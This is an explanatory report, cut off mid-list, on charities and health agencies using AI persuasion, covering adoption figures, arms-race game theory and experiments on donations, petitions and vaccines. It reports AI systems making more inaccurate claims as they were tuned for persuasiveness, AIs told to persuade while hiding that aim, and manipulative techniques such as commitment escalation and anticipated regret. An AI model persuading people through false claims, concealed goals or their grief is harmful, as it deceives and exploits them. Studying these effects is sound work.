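# When good causes use AI persuasion: incentives, arms races and the prospects for restraint

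## The problem and the ideas needed to follow it

Charities, advocacy groups and public-health agencies try to persuade people to give money, write to a legislator or take a vaccine. For most of their history they relied on leaflets, letters and advertisements, and on a small number of staff and volunteers who could talk to people one at a time. Since 2024, companies have sold these organisations AI systems that hold conversations with supporters by email and text message. An organisation can gain from using such a system while some of the harm falls on others, so it is hard for any one of them to refuse it alone.

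Suppose a hospice and a food bank in the same town share a list of ten thousand likely donors. A software company offers each of them an AI that will write to everyone on the list, answer replies and ask for a gift when a donor seems ready. The hospice's director thinks some donors will find this tiresome and a few will start to doubt every friendly message from any charity. But she also expects the food bank to accept the offer, and the donors have only so much to give. The food bank's director likewise expects the hospice to accept.

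Both are benevolent causes, that is, organisations that seek to influence people for a public or charitable purpose they sincerely believe is good. The label describes their intention, so a benevolent cause can still be wrong. PETA, The Salvation Army and UNICEF USA all use the same company's AI fundraiser, and few people would endorse every aim of all three. The product on offer is optimised AI persuasion, meaning messages or conversations written by an AI system that someone has prompted, trained or tested to change what people believe or do. The persuadee is the person these messages or conversations are meant to influence.

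A leaflet gives every reader the same words and can't respond to their doubts. A mass email can include the reader's name and last gift, but it can't respond either, whereas an AI agent can. *Can AI Raise Money and Not Replace Humans?* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2025) describes a fundraising agent called Wren, run by William & Mary, a university in Virginia. When the university received the top classification for American research universities, Wren sent the news to the donors assigned to it. Several wrote back to ask what the status meant and how the university would keep it, and Wren replied almost at once with examples of work under way on campus.

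The other difference is capacity. William & Mary had more than 30,000 donors the previous year but only enough staff for meaningful contact with about 10,000. According to *Agents for Good*, a sales page from Blackbaud, a large supplier of fundraising software, a human officer who looks after large gifts typically handles 75 to 150 people at a time, while the company's AI agent can handle about 1,200. Once the charity has paid for the software, each extra conversation takes almost no staff time, and the AI can keep talking with a donor who needs six exchanges before deciding.

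### How far organisations had gone by late 2026

Most charities that use AI use it for office work. The fullest figures come from the Charity Digital Skills Report, a yearly survey of UK charities that drew 807 responses in 2026. Civil Society's *Trust issues rise as charities' AI adoption continues* (2026) reported that 79% used AI routinely, up from 76% a year earlier. The survey's co-author Zoe Amar told Ballam (2026), in *The Charity Digital Skills Report 2026*, that the share using it actively and strategically had risen from 25% to 38%.

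Charities mostly use AI for modest tasks. The most common use was administration and project management, at 63% of charities, according to the survey authors' introduction in The Wheel's *New Publication* (2026). *What the Charity Digital Skills Report 2026 tells us about the future* (McMinn, 2026) lists everyday jobs such as emails and meeting notes at 60%, research at 47% and generating ideas at 43%. Only 9% used AI for new fundraising products and services built on language models, the category that would include live conversations with donors.

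In some uses between note-taking and live conversation, AI drafts persuasive text and a person can read it before sending it. In SMK's *If I were Chief AI Officer of My Human Rights Campaign* (2026), a guide from a UK body that trains campaigners, the campaigner Rasha Daya cites early results from the same survey showing that 40% of charities generate social media content with AI. UK Fundraising's *Charity Digital Skills Report 2026* (2026) reported that 45% use AI for grant applications, which are also persuasion, aimed at a funder.

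The use of AI for live persuasive conversation has gone furthest in the United States. Givzey sells an AI fundraiser called a "virtual engagement officer" and tells donors that they are dealing with an AI. The product raised $2 million across 50 institutions between October 2024 and July 2025. The company later put the total above $20 million, from 200 client organisations, according to Pulse 2.0's *Givzey*. That is roughly $100,000 per client. In March 2026, Blackbaud made its own agent generally available to American users of one of its donor databases, so charities on that system can now use the AI alongside their donor records.

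These are the sellers' own figures, and they do not separate what the AI brought in from what donors would have given anyway. The results also depend heavily on which donors the AI contacts. Bucknell University assigned strong prospects to its AI and raised over $250,000, after hoping for $50,000 or $60,000 at most. William & Mary began cautiously, with people who had never given or seemed unlikely to give much, and its head of fundraising thinks better prospects would have produced better results. The totals show that live AI fundraising is in regular use, but they are weak evidence of how much it persuades.

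Fundraising by text message is more mixed. NextGen America sent open-ended questions in a million texts and got replies to 5.8% of them, or about 58,000, far more than a small team can answer by hand. *5 Ways Nonprofits Can Use AI to Turn SMS Conversations Into Donations* (2026), a Nonprofit Tech for Good post sponsored by a texting company, recommends using AI to sort the replies, score their mood and flag people who sound likely to give, while staff write the answers. Election campaigns have gone further. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) reports on bots that campaigns have taught to sound like a candidate and that hold text conversations with voters.

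Advocacy groups are getting conflicting advice about AI. In Reingold's *It's About Time*, a consultancy offers them software that turns one call to action into 50 versions for different audiences, then automatically adjusts the messages to increase the response. Daya's guide proposes restrictions, including a rule that campaigners should not use AI where they cannot check its output. That rule is hard to follow in live conversation. At the Illinois Institute of Technology, the AI fundraiser made a year-end video and texted it to everyone in its portfolio before its supervisor had seen it. She panicked briefly, then found that it had used only approved material.

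Health agencies had the least to show. Harrison, Tatton and colleagues (2026), in *The Current Roles of AI in Public Health Practice*, screened 5,400 records for evidence that public-health bodies were using AI in their actual work, and found eight reports. Three concerned chatbots, and none of the three was a straightforward tool of persuasion:

- Maya, on the website of a Texas nutrition programme for mothers and young children, helps people find offices and report lost benefit cards. Nineteen mothers interviewed about it found it useful.
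- CareCall telephones socially isolated people in South Korea and alerts public workers to possible trouble. The 21 workers interviewed mostly liked it, though it added to their workload, partly because some people would not talk to an AI and staff had to ring them back.
- S.A.R.A.H., from the World Health Organization, came closest to persuasion, since part of its job was to counter false health claims. When researchers gave it ten such claims, some of its replies changed the subject or offered no evidence, and they warned that it could erode trust in the organisation. It was offline by January 2026.

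For their review, Harrison and colleagues stopped searching in July 2025, left out outbreaks, when agencies have the most urgent need to persuade, and counted only uses that someone had written up. They note that small local teams may use AI and never publish. Eight reports is therefore a minimum, though a low one. It fits the charity figures, in which drafting with AI is common, while live persuasion by AI is established in one area of fundraising and scarce elsewhere.

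### Why each would accept

The hospice and the food bank can each use the AI or hold back, which makes four possible outcomes. If the AI mostly moves gifts from one charity to the other and brings in little new money, each director would rank the outcomes as follows.

| | Food bank holds back | Food bank uses the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospice holds back** | Second best for both | Worst for the hospice, best for the food bank |
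| **Hospice uses the AI** | Best for the hospice, worst for the food bank | Third best for both |

In the column where the food bank holds back, the hospice gets its best outcome by using the AI and its second best by holding back too. In the column where the food bank uses the AI, the hospice gets its third-best outcome by using it too and its worst by holding back. Using the AI is therefore better for the hospice whatever the food bank does. An option that is best for a party whatever the others do is called a dominant strategy. The table is symmetrical, so the food bank has the same one.

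So both use it. This outcome is the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices in which no party can do better by changing its own choice alone. Yet both directors prefer the top left corner, where they keep roughly the same gifts, pay for no software and don't disturb their donors. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party has a dominant strategy, but both are worse off following it than if neither had. The name comes from a story the mathematician Albert Tucker told in 1950 about two suspects in separate rooms. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both serve longer if they both confess than if they both keep quiet.

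A phone call between the directors would not solve the problem, because even if they agreed to refuse the AI, each would still have a reason to sign the contract.

The dilemma depends on the ranking. If the AI brought in many new donations from people nobody had contacted in years, both charities might be better off using it than not, and there would be no dilemma. Givzey's founder makes roughly this case when he describes donors who feel that no one at their old university has been in touch for twenty years.

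### From two charities to a whole sector

The dilemma arises from an externality, a harm or benefit of one party's action that falls on others. If the hospice's AI wears out a donor's patience, the food bank loses too, and the hospice may not notice. Givzey reports that only 0.1% of donors opt out, but that figure counts people who tell one organisation to stop, not those who say nothing and then ignore the next charity's appeal. Grant-making offers an early example of an externality. Charities save time by writing applications with AI, but the burden of reading them falls on funders, more than half of whom report changes in how many applications arrive and how repetitive they are.

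With many charities the problem becomes a collective-action problem, in which each party does best by acting one way, yet all would be better off if none did. A little algebra shows why numbers matter. Let *n* charities write to the same donors. Each one that uses the AI gains an amount *g* for itself and does damage worth *c* to donors' goodwill, which all *n* charities share equally. Using the AI changes a charity's own position by *g* − *c*/*n*, so it pays whenever *g* is larger than *c*/*n*. If all of them use it, each bears *n* shares of *c*/*n*, and ends up with *g* − *c*. The sector is caught whenever

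*c*/*n* < *g* < *c*.

With two charities, using the AI is worthwhile for a charity only if its gain exceeds half the damage, but with two hundred, the gain need only exceed a two-hundredth of the damage. As the number of charities grows, a smaller gain is enough to tempt a charity into doing harm that it would regret if every charity did the same. The algebra leaves out what the people being persuaded lose in time, peace or trust, which does not appear in any charity's accounts.

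### When trust would be enough

Not every standoff of this kind is a prisoner's dilemma. The hospice's supporters might be mostly bereaved families, and its director might value being known for human contact more than the extra gifts she could win by being the only one to use the AI. If the food bank's director feels much the same, both directors rank mutual restraint first and being the only one to use the AI second. This reverses the top two ranks of a prisoner's dilemma and leaves the others unchanged.

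| | Food bank holds back | Food bank uses the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospice holds back** | Best for both | Worst for the hospice, second best for the food bank |
| **Hospice uses the AI** | Second best for the hospice, worst for the food bank | Third best for both |

This is a coordination game, in which each party will hold back if it trusts the others to. It has two equilibria, one where both charities hold back and one where both use the AI. In either, a charity would do worse by switching alone. Which one they reach depends on what each expects of the other. A phone call between the directors now helps, because neither has a reason to break her word. But if the hospice's director thinks it likely enough that the food bank has already signed, she will sign too.

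Benevolent causes care about more than income, which might lead them to play the coordination game more often than rival companies do, but conviction can have the opposite effect. A director who believes that her hospice does more good per pound than the food bank will count a gift won from the food bank as a gain for the world, which puts her back in the first table. Each director may also not know which table the other has in mind.

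### Three conditions

For well-meaning organisations to end up in an arms race that none of them wants, three things have to be true.

The problem exists only if AI persuasion benefits the organisation that uses it. If AI conversations raise no more money and change no more minds than an ordinary letter, an organisation loses nothing by declining to use them. Sellers' totals are not enough to establish a benefit. That requires experiments that compare people who had the conversation with similar people who did not.

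Part of the harm must also fall on others. If an organisation bore all the harm from wearing out its supporters, it would have its own reasons to hold back, and nobody else would need to worry.

A further condition is that no one can impose the same limit on every charity. If a regulator, a code of practice with penalties or the company that runs the donor database could do so, the hospice could hold back without losing gifts to the food bank. Charities' own policies cannot set a common limit, because each covers only the charity that wrote it, and many charities have no policy. In the 2026 survey, 44% of charities were taking no action to manage the risks of AI, and only 36% of small charities had an AI policy.

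## What a single cause gains

An organisation gains from AI persuasion only if people act differently because of it. A donor who says in a survey that she feels warmer towards a hospice has not yet given it anything, so the most useful experiments count gifts, signatures and vaccinations. In each, researchers randomly assigned people to talk to the AI or not. The groups start out alike on average, so a later difference too large to be luck is probably due to the conversation.

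### The Save the Children experiment

The experiment closest to a charity's situation, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared an AI with professional fundraisers. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a British firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. They chose Save the Children to give the canvassers the best chance of doing well, paid them £140 an hour and offered cash prizes for persuasiveness. The AI was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give people concrete facts about what one person's donation achieves.

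The 2,888 persuadees came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. A computer program sent 1,528 of them to the AI and 1,019 to a canvasser. The other 341, the control group, chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. All the conversations were by text, and those about the charity typically lasted ten minutes. Each persuadee could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

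People who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 percentage points more of the bonus than the control group, or about 21p more each. People who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 points more. The AI's lead over the canvassers was 14.7 points (plausible range 11.3 to 18.1), which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The lead came more from larger gifts than from extra givers. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, while the average gift among those who gave was 12.9 points higher.

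Typing may have handicapped the canvassers. They couldn't paste in prepared answers or start a reply while waiting for their partner, and they might do better in person or by telephone. The result applies to text messages and email, the channels for which companies now sell AI fundraisers.

### Whether people knew it was an AI

Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell the people being persuaded whether they were talking to a person or a machine, or ask them to guess. A charity that announces its AI, as Givzey's clients do, can't assume it would get the same result. Two other experiments in which researchers did tell people had mixed results.

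Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?* describes studies in which people read written appeals clearly labelled as coming from a human or an AI fundraiser. In the first, 345 people each had 100 tokens, which the researchers later turned into money, and could give any number to a seriously ill girl. When the appeal told her story in the first person, readers gave the AI fundraiser 69.8 tokens on average and the human one 50.2. When the appeal used the third person, they gave the AI 44.8 and the human 74.7. The AI therefore came close to the best human result with a first-person story but fell far short of it with a third-person one. This pattern disappeared when the appeal was for an anonymous group instead of one person, so it may not carry over to a charity such as a food bank, which usually asks on behalf of many people.

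The other experiment tested conversation, but the AI was not instructed to persuade. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. The researchers told people whether their adviser was an AI or a person. Everyone paired with the AI believed this, but only 64% of those paired with a person did. The average gift was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. People rated the AI as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but the differences in giving were small enough to be chance.

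The AI in that experiment mostly went along with what people already wanted. When the researchers asked the same model directly how to split the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 tries, but the amounts it suggested in conversation averaged £36.70, close to the human advisers' £35.90. A charity that adds a helpful, neutral chatbot to its website should therefore not expect it to increase donations. The Save the Children result probably depended on telling the AI to raise money, although the two experiments also differed in the sum at stake and in whether people knew about the AI.

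### Petitions, and who acts

Advocacy groups usually want signatures before they want money. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK, using real petitions such as the Woodland Trust's on protecting trees and Refugee Action's on letting asylum seekers work. Each participant talked for about seven minutes, either with an AI instructed to win a signature without revealing that aim or with one that discussed a neutral topic. Those who wanted to sign then entered their name and email address on the petition's website, and the researchers counted only people who finished.

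The persuasive conversation raised signing by 12.8 points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second, which used newer AI models and different persuasion strategies. Signers also agreed to receive updates by email, so each extra signature gave the organisation someone it could ask for money later.

The same conversations had a smaller effect on giving. In the first experiment, participants had a bonus of between 50p and £4 and could donate any part of it to the organisation behind the petition. Those who had talked to the persuasive AI gave 8p more on average. The share of the bonus they donated was 4.9 percentage points higher, less than a quarter of the effect in the Save the Children experiment. One likely reason is that the AI had argued for signing the petition, not for donating.

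Participants could also move the money they had raised to GiveWell, which recommends the charities it considers most effective. After the persuasive conversation, the share who kept the money with the petition's sponsor was 11.3 percentage points higher. In the second experiment, participants chose where to send 25p of the researchers' money, and the share who picked the sponsor rose by 6.1 percentage points. The sponsor gained in both cases, but the total going to charity may not have grown, because part of the gain would otherwise have gone to another good cause.

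The AI moved people to act mainly when they already agreed with the petition, and changed opinions mainly among people who did not. Hackenburg and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so the split is less certain than their main results, but another finding supports it. Across the 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type in the first experiment, those that changed opinions most were no better than the rest at getting signatures. A sceptic who is won over may still not sign, while someone who already agrees may only need a prompt. The hospice's existing donors are the people most likely to respond.

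### Two vaccine trials

Two of the randomised trials of AI chatbots about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes almost all cervical cancer, seem to contradict each other.

Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, ran a cluster trial in 180 middle-school classes in Shanghai and Anhui Province in China, randomly assigning whole classes rather than individual parents. For two weeks, parents in half the classes could use a chatbot built on GPT-4 and a database of official vaccine information, and coordinators sent them the link again every four days. The other parents got only the usual local promotion of the vaccine. At the end, 7.1% of the chatbot group (92 of 1,294 parents) had vaccinated their daughters or booked an appointment, against 1.8% of the comparison group (25 of 1,377).

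Most of that difference was in bookings. In the chatbot group, 75 parents had booked and 17 had vaccinated, while in the other group 24 had booked and one had vaccinated. The trial lasted only two weeks, and the version of the vaccine most parents preferred was so scarce that they could wait six months or longer for it. Booking was therefore close to the most a parent could do in that time, though some bookings may never have led to a vaccination. The researchers checked vaccinations against official records but relied on parents' own reports for bookings.

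*Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) reports the second trial, which analysed 930 parents in the United States, Canada and the UK who had not vaccinated their children and mostly did not plan to. At the start, they rated their chance of vaccinating in the next year at 28 out of 100 on average. Some talked for at least three minutes with one of two chatbots that tried to persuade them to vaccinate, some spent at least three minutes on material from their own country's health agency, and some got no message. The chatbots raised parents' stated likelihood of vaccinating by 7.1 and 10.3 points compared with no message. But one chatbot did no better than the official material, and the other, which gave shorter and chattier answers, did 5.2 points worse.

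| | China | United States, Canada and UK |
|---|---|---|
| **Contact with the AI** | Two weeks' access, with a reminder every four days | One conversation of at least three minutes |
| **Comparison** | Usual local promotion | No message, or official material for at least three minutes |
| **Willingness to vaccinate** | No difference | Higher than with no message, no higher than with official material |
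| **Vaccination** | 7.1% vaccinated or booked, against 1.8% | No increase over either comparison |

The second trial shows how much the choice of comparison matters, because its chatbot looked successful compared with no message but disappointing compared with an official web page. "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test," the trial's senior author, Sharath Chandra Guntuku, said in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools* (2026). The Chinese trial had no group that received a good leaflet and a reminder every four days. Such a group might also have made more bookings, and without one nobody can tell how much of the chatbot's effect came from the conversation rather than the reminders. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the reminders alone may have raised interest.

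The time parents spend with the material matters as well as its content. In an earlier American trial by Xu and colleagues, the chatbot beat an official brochure, but Sehgal and colleagues point out that parents had to spend only one minute on the brochure and spent an average of twelve with the chatbot. A three-minute minimum for both removes that advantage in time, but it probably makes the official material look more effective than it would be in practice, since few hesitant parents would spend three minutes on a government web page without being paid.

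Differences between the comparison groups can't fully explain these results. In the three-country trial, the chatbots did not raise vaccination even compared with no message, and did not lead more parents to click a link to book a pharmacy appointment. The Chinese parents had two weeks with the chatbot instead of a few minutes, and nearly three-quarters of them were already willing to vaccinate. The chatbot did not change that willingness, but it led many more parents to talk to a health professional (49.1% against 17.6%). This fits the petition experiments, in which the AI got people to act mostly when they already agreed. The three-country trial was a much harder test because most of the parents it recruited did not agree.

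### Helping a group reach its goal

Some causes, such as a flood defence or a village hall, need many people to contribute before anyone benefits. Economists study this with public-goods games, in which players decide how much to pay into a common pot. Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, recruited 1,283 people to play one in groups of about five. In each of five rounds, every player received ten tokens, worth real money, and chose how many to pay in. If the group paid in an average of six tokens each, it avoided an imaginary flood and players kept their remaining tokens. If it fell short, there was an 80% chance that everyone lost everything for that round. Each player therefore did best when the others paid.

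In some groups, each player proposed a payment, chatted with an AI assistant that encouraged a larger one, and then made a final choice. These groups reached the target in an average of 4.29 of the five rounds, compared with 3.75 for groups with no assistant. Groups with a second assistant, which adapted its arguments to the player's attitude to sharing, averaged 4.20, while a fixed written message had almost no effect (3.76). Average payments rose only slightly with the first assistant, from 6.30 tokens to 6.62, but small increases were enough for more groups to reach the target.

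The benefit came almost entirely in the early rounds and then faded, even though the assistant kept talking to players before every decision. An assistant told to encourage players to keep their tokens did more harm than the helpful one did good. Groups with it reached the target in an average of only 2.54 of the game's rounds, or 2.04 when it adapted to the player, and the effect lasted through the game. A cause that uses AI to rally people may therefore face an opponent who can discourage them more easily.

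### What remains after a few months

In September 2026, about four and a half months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the people from the Save the Children experiment a new £1 bonus and asked again how much they wanted to donate. By then, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. The AI led by 1.4 points, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2.2 points in the canvassers' favour to 5.0 in the AI's. Even the top of that range is far below the original lead of 14.7 points.

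The charity keeps the money it raised on the day even though the effect fades. But the fading means one conversation probably won't turn someone into a regular giver, and regular givers usually provide much of a fundraiser's long-term value. The follow-up found no sign that the AI had put people off giving, although a single conversation followed by months without contact is a weak test of that. To get the effect again, a charity will have to start another conversation. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated requests for gifts build on each other or become less effective, but the fading in the public-goods game is a reason to doubt that they build.

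Opinions followed the same course. In the same paper's other experiments, on UK policy questions, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the vaccine trial, randomised 1,297 parents. After 45 days, neither chatbot had a lasting effect on their intentions, while the official material still had a modest one.

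### The problem of reach

Nearly all the people in these experiments had agreed to take part, and most were paid. Their attention was therefore much easier to get than that of donors, who lose nothing by ignoring an unexpected message from a charity. In the Save the Children experiment, the people being persuaded earned about £12 an hour, or roughly £2 for a ten-minute conversation, and talking to the AI raised 21p more than having no conversation.

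The largest unknown in any estimate of the gain is how many people will have a conversation with the AI. When NextGen America sent its million texts, 5.8% of people replied, and replying takes less commitment than a ten-minute conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that getting people to engage at all is the main obstacle to changing behaviour with AI, because all eight persuasion strategies in their second petition experiment worked, and the choice of strategy mattered much less than whether people had the conversation.

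This may be harder if the sender says it wants to persuade. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the UK to imagine a campaign contacting them about an issue they cared about. In the UK, people were less willing to take part if the campaign said it wanted to persuade rather than inform them, but in the United States the difference was not clear. Saying that an AI would do the talking had no clear effect on willingness in either country, though it made people think worse of the contact and the organisation behind it.

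In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), the Oxford researcher Felix Simon argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 with traditional campaign methods, including the cost of reaching people. The AI's words cost almost nothing, but the saving is only about a quarter to a half because most of the money goes on finding people who will listen.

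In the Chinese trial, class teachers invited the parents, an advantage few charities have. Of 3,894 parents, 3,304 joined, and at least 81% of those in the chatbot group used the chatbot, typically for about three minutes. A school or doctor's surgery that people already deal with can get many of them to try an AI, but an unfamiliar charity sending a text can't expect similar uptake.

### What a fundraising director could expect

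Suppose the hospice's director has the AI message all ten thousand people on her list, and the same share reply as replied to NextGen. She would get 580 conversations. If the AI asked those people to sign a petition and did as well as in the experiments, it would bring in between 74 and 114 extra signatures, or about one for every hundred people on the list. That estimate is generous, since many of the 580 would stop after a line or two. But people who reply to a hospice are likely to be fond of it already, and an AI has the most effect on such people.

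She can't forecast income from the 21p. It was a share of £1 that people had just received from researchers, and nobody knows whether the same conversation would get a family to give £50, or £10 a month. She also shouldn't expect the AI to raise three times as much as her own staff, who know her donors and can visit them.

The size of the gain also depends on what she would have done otherwise. If she would have sent the same people a good letter, the vaccine trial suggests that the AI may add little or nothing. It could add more among the donors her staff never have time for, such as the 20,000 or so whom William & Mary could not properly contact, because they would often hear nothing otherwise. Even there, she should compare the AI with a cheap email before crediting it with every gift.

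A hospice fundraiser can find out what AI persuasion gains her by splitting her list at random, using the AI with one half and her usual appeal with the other, and counting all gifts, complaints and cancellations for a year. Until then, a reasonable guess is that gifts will rise modestly among people who already like the hospice, and that the gain won't carry over from one appeal to the next. That may still be worth the price of the software.

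## Which parts of the method do the work, and what they do to accuracy

The hospice's director can make her AI more persuasive by choosing a different model, rewriting the prompt (the instructions the AI works from), paying for extra training, giving the AI facts about each donor, or testing several versions and keeping the best. Some of these methods increase persuasiveness far more than others, and several of the stronger ones also lead the AI to make more false claims.

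### What each lever adds

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured the effect of each lever in three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI instructed to change their mind, and rated it again. On average across versions of the AI, opinion moved 9.4 points further than in a control group, and each lever changed that figure by a different amount.

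| Lever | What the researchers compared | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Ten times the computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Newer version of a model | GPT-4o from March 2025 against GPT-4o from August 2024 | 3.50 |
| Prompt | An instruction to use facts and evidence against an instruction simply to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Training on successful conversations | With against without | 0.26 (could be chance) |
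| Picking the best of at least 12 draft replies | With against without | 2.32 for models anyone can download, 0.63 for leading commercial models |
| Personalisation | With against without facts about the person | 0.43 |
| Best combinations of all these | Against the average version | 6.5 |

A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than the developer's later training did. The two versions of GPT-4o were about equally large, but their persuasiveness differed by more than the 3.19 points the researchers predicted from a hundredfold increase in computing power. An update from the developer could therefore make the hospice's AI noticeably more persuasive without anyone at the hospice choosing this.

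Changing the prompt costs nothing. Two prompts based on well-known techniques did worse than a plain instruction to persuade. One told the AI to fit its arguments to the listener's moral values, and the other told it to draw out the listener's own views before arguing.

The researchers trained a separate model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind the most. At every turn, the persuading AI drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one this model scored highest. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, free model from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A charity could do the same without an expensive model, but it would need records of thousands of conversations and their results.

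The last row comes closest to what an organisation does when it tests many versions and keeps the most effective ones. The researchers used a statistical model to find the most persuasive combinations of AI model, prompt, training and personalisation, and these moved opinion by 15.9 points.

### Personalisation adds little

In the levers study, personalisation added at most one point with each of the three methods tested. All three gave the AI each person's starting opinion and their reasons for it, and two also gave it facts such as age, education and party. People often worry that an AI will use such information to learn each person's weak points and press on them.

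A smaller experiment seemed to show a much larger effect from personalization. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person faced either another participant or GPT-4, and some opponents could see the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. With those facts, GPT-4 had 81.2% higher odds of bringing people closer to its side than a human opponent without them. Without the facts, its odds were 21.9% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Human opponents did no better with the facts.

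The original article reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the facts than without them. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that finding in September 2026 because of a calculation error. The odds were still 48.7% higher with the facts, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. Each version took part in only 150 debates, too few to tell a large benefit from none.

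The levers study had far more people and gave a much narrower range, from 0.22 to 0.64 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear benefit from tailoring when GPT-4 wrote single messages to Americans about immigration and schools. Its two experiments could reliably detect a difference of two points, so they rule out a large gain but not a gain of half a point.

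Personalisation may still help more in some conditions. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. Choosing the right argument for the listener may matter more when an AI has room for only one than when it can give twenty. If so, personalisation would help more in a text message than in a long conversation, though that is a guess.

An AI persuades nearly as well without a file of ordinary facts about the person, which mostly contradicts the common picture. This is partly because people tell it what they care about as they talk. The hospice's director could keep her donor records out of the prompt and probably lose very little.

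But none of these researchers gave the AI information about a person's real vulnerabilities. The hospice knows which of its donors lost a husband last spring, and the experiments do not show that an AI told to use that grief would fail to persuade them.

### Why more claims persuade more

The number of facts the AI gave about the subject mattered much more. In the levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When prompted for facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts.

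A later set of experiments, which ended with the Save the Children test, gives stronger evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues set AI models against 56 debaters in text conversations about UK policy. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing, but the AI moved opinion by 6.0 points more than they did.

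The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours. The debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI's lead fell to 4.1 points.

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly human speed and length. It normally replied in under a second with 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under the limits, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Its conversations had about as many turns as before, so the difference did not come from people giving up on a slower partner.

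The number of claims each group made accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders (R² = 0.89). The fit was just as close among the human groups alone.

The number of claims is probably not the whole explanation. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% rise from about three to fewer than five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many but was only as persuasive. Either the debaters' claims were individually more persuasive than the AI's, or extra claims add less once a conversation already has several.

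### What happens to accuracy

Accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than all claims did, with an R² of 0.75 against 0.89. The number of false claims a persuader made was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether the people being persuaded felt it had "lied or made things up". False claims were also linked as closely as true ones to people's feeling that they had learned a lot.

In the levers study, several of the changes that made an AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. An AI with web search scored each claim, and its scores agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers. When the prompt asked for facts and evidence, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The newer version's share of accurate claims was also 12.5 percentage points lower than the older version's. Picking the best of 12 drafts made the free models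 more persuasive but lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

The most persuasive combinations made about 22 claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. The average version made between five and six, and 16.0% were inaccurate. That is roughly six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one for the average version.

False claims did not seem to cause the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up its evidence, it made more false claims but persuaded no better. Lin and colleagues found something similar in experiments on elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, concluding that the accuracy of an AI's claims did not help predict how far it moved voters (quoted in Olejnik 2026, *Weaponising AI*).

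A likely explanation is that an AI told to supply twenty facts soon runs out of well-supported ones and adds weaker ones. If listeners can't tell the difference, a false claim persuades them about as well as a true one. An organisation that measures only persuasion therefore gets no warning when its AI starts making things up.

### Getting people to act

Facts were less important when the aim was to get people to do something. In their petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies, each with about a thousand people:

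- **Information about the issue** gave facts and evidence about the problem.
- **Information about impact** showed what one person's action achieves.
- **Emotional activation** used vivid images to arouse empathy and outrage.
- **Implementation intentions** helped the person plan when and how to act.
- **Identity labelling** described the person as someone who acts on their values.
- **Commitment escalation** asked for small agreements first, then larger ones, ending in a pledge.
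- **Anticipated regret** asked the person to imagine how they would feel if they did nothing.
- **The combined strategy** let the AI choose among the other seven.

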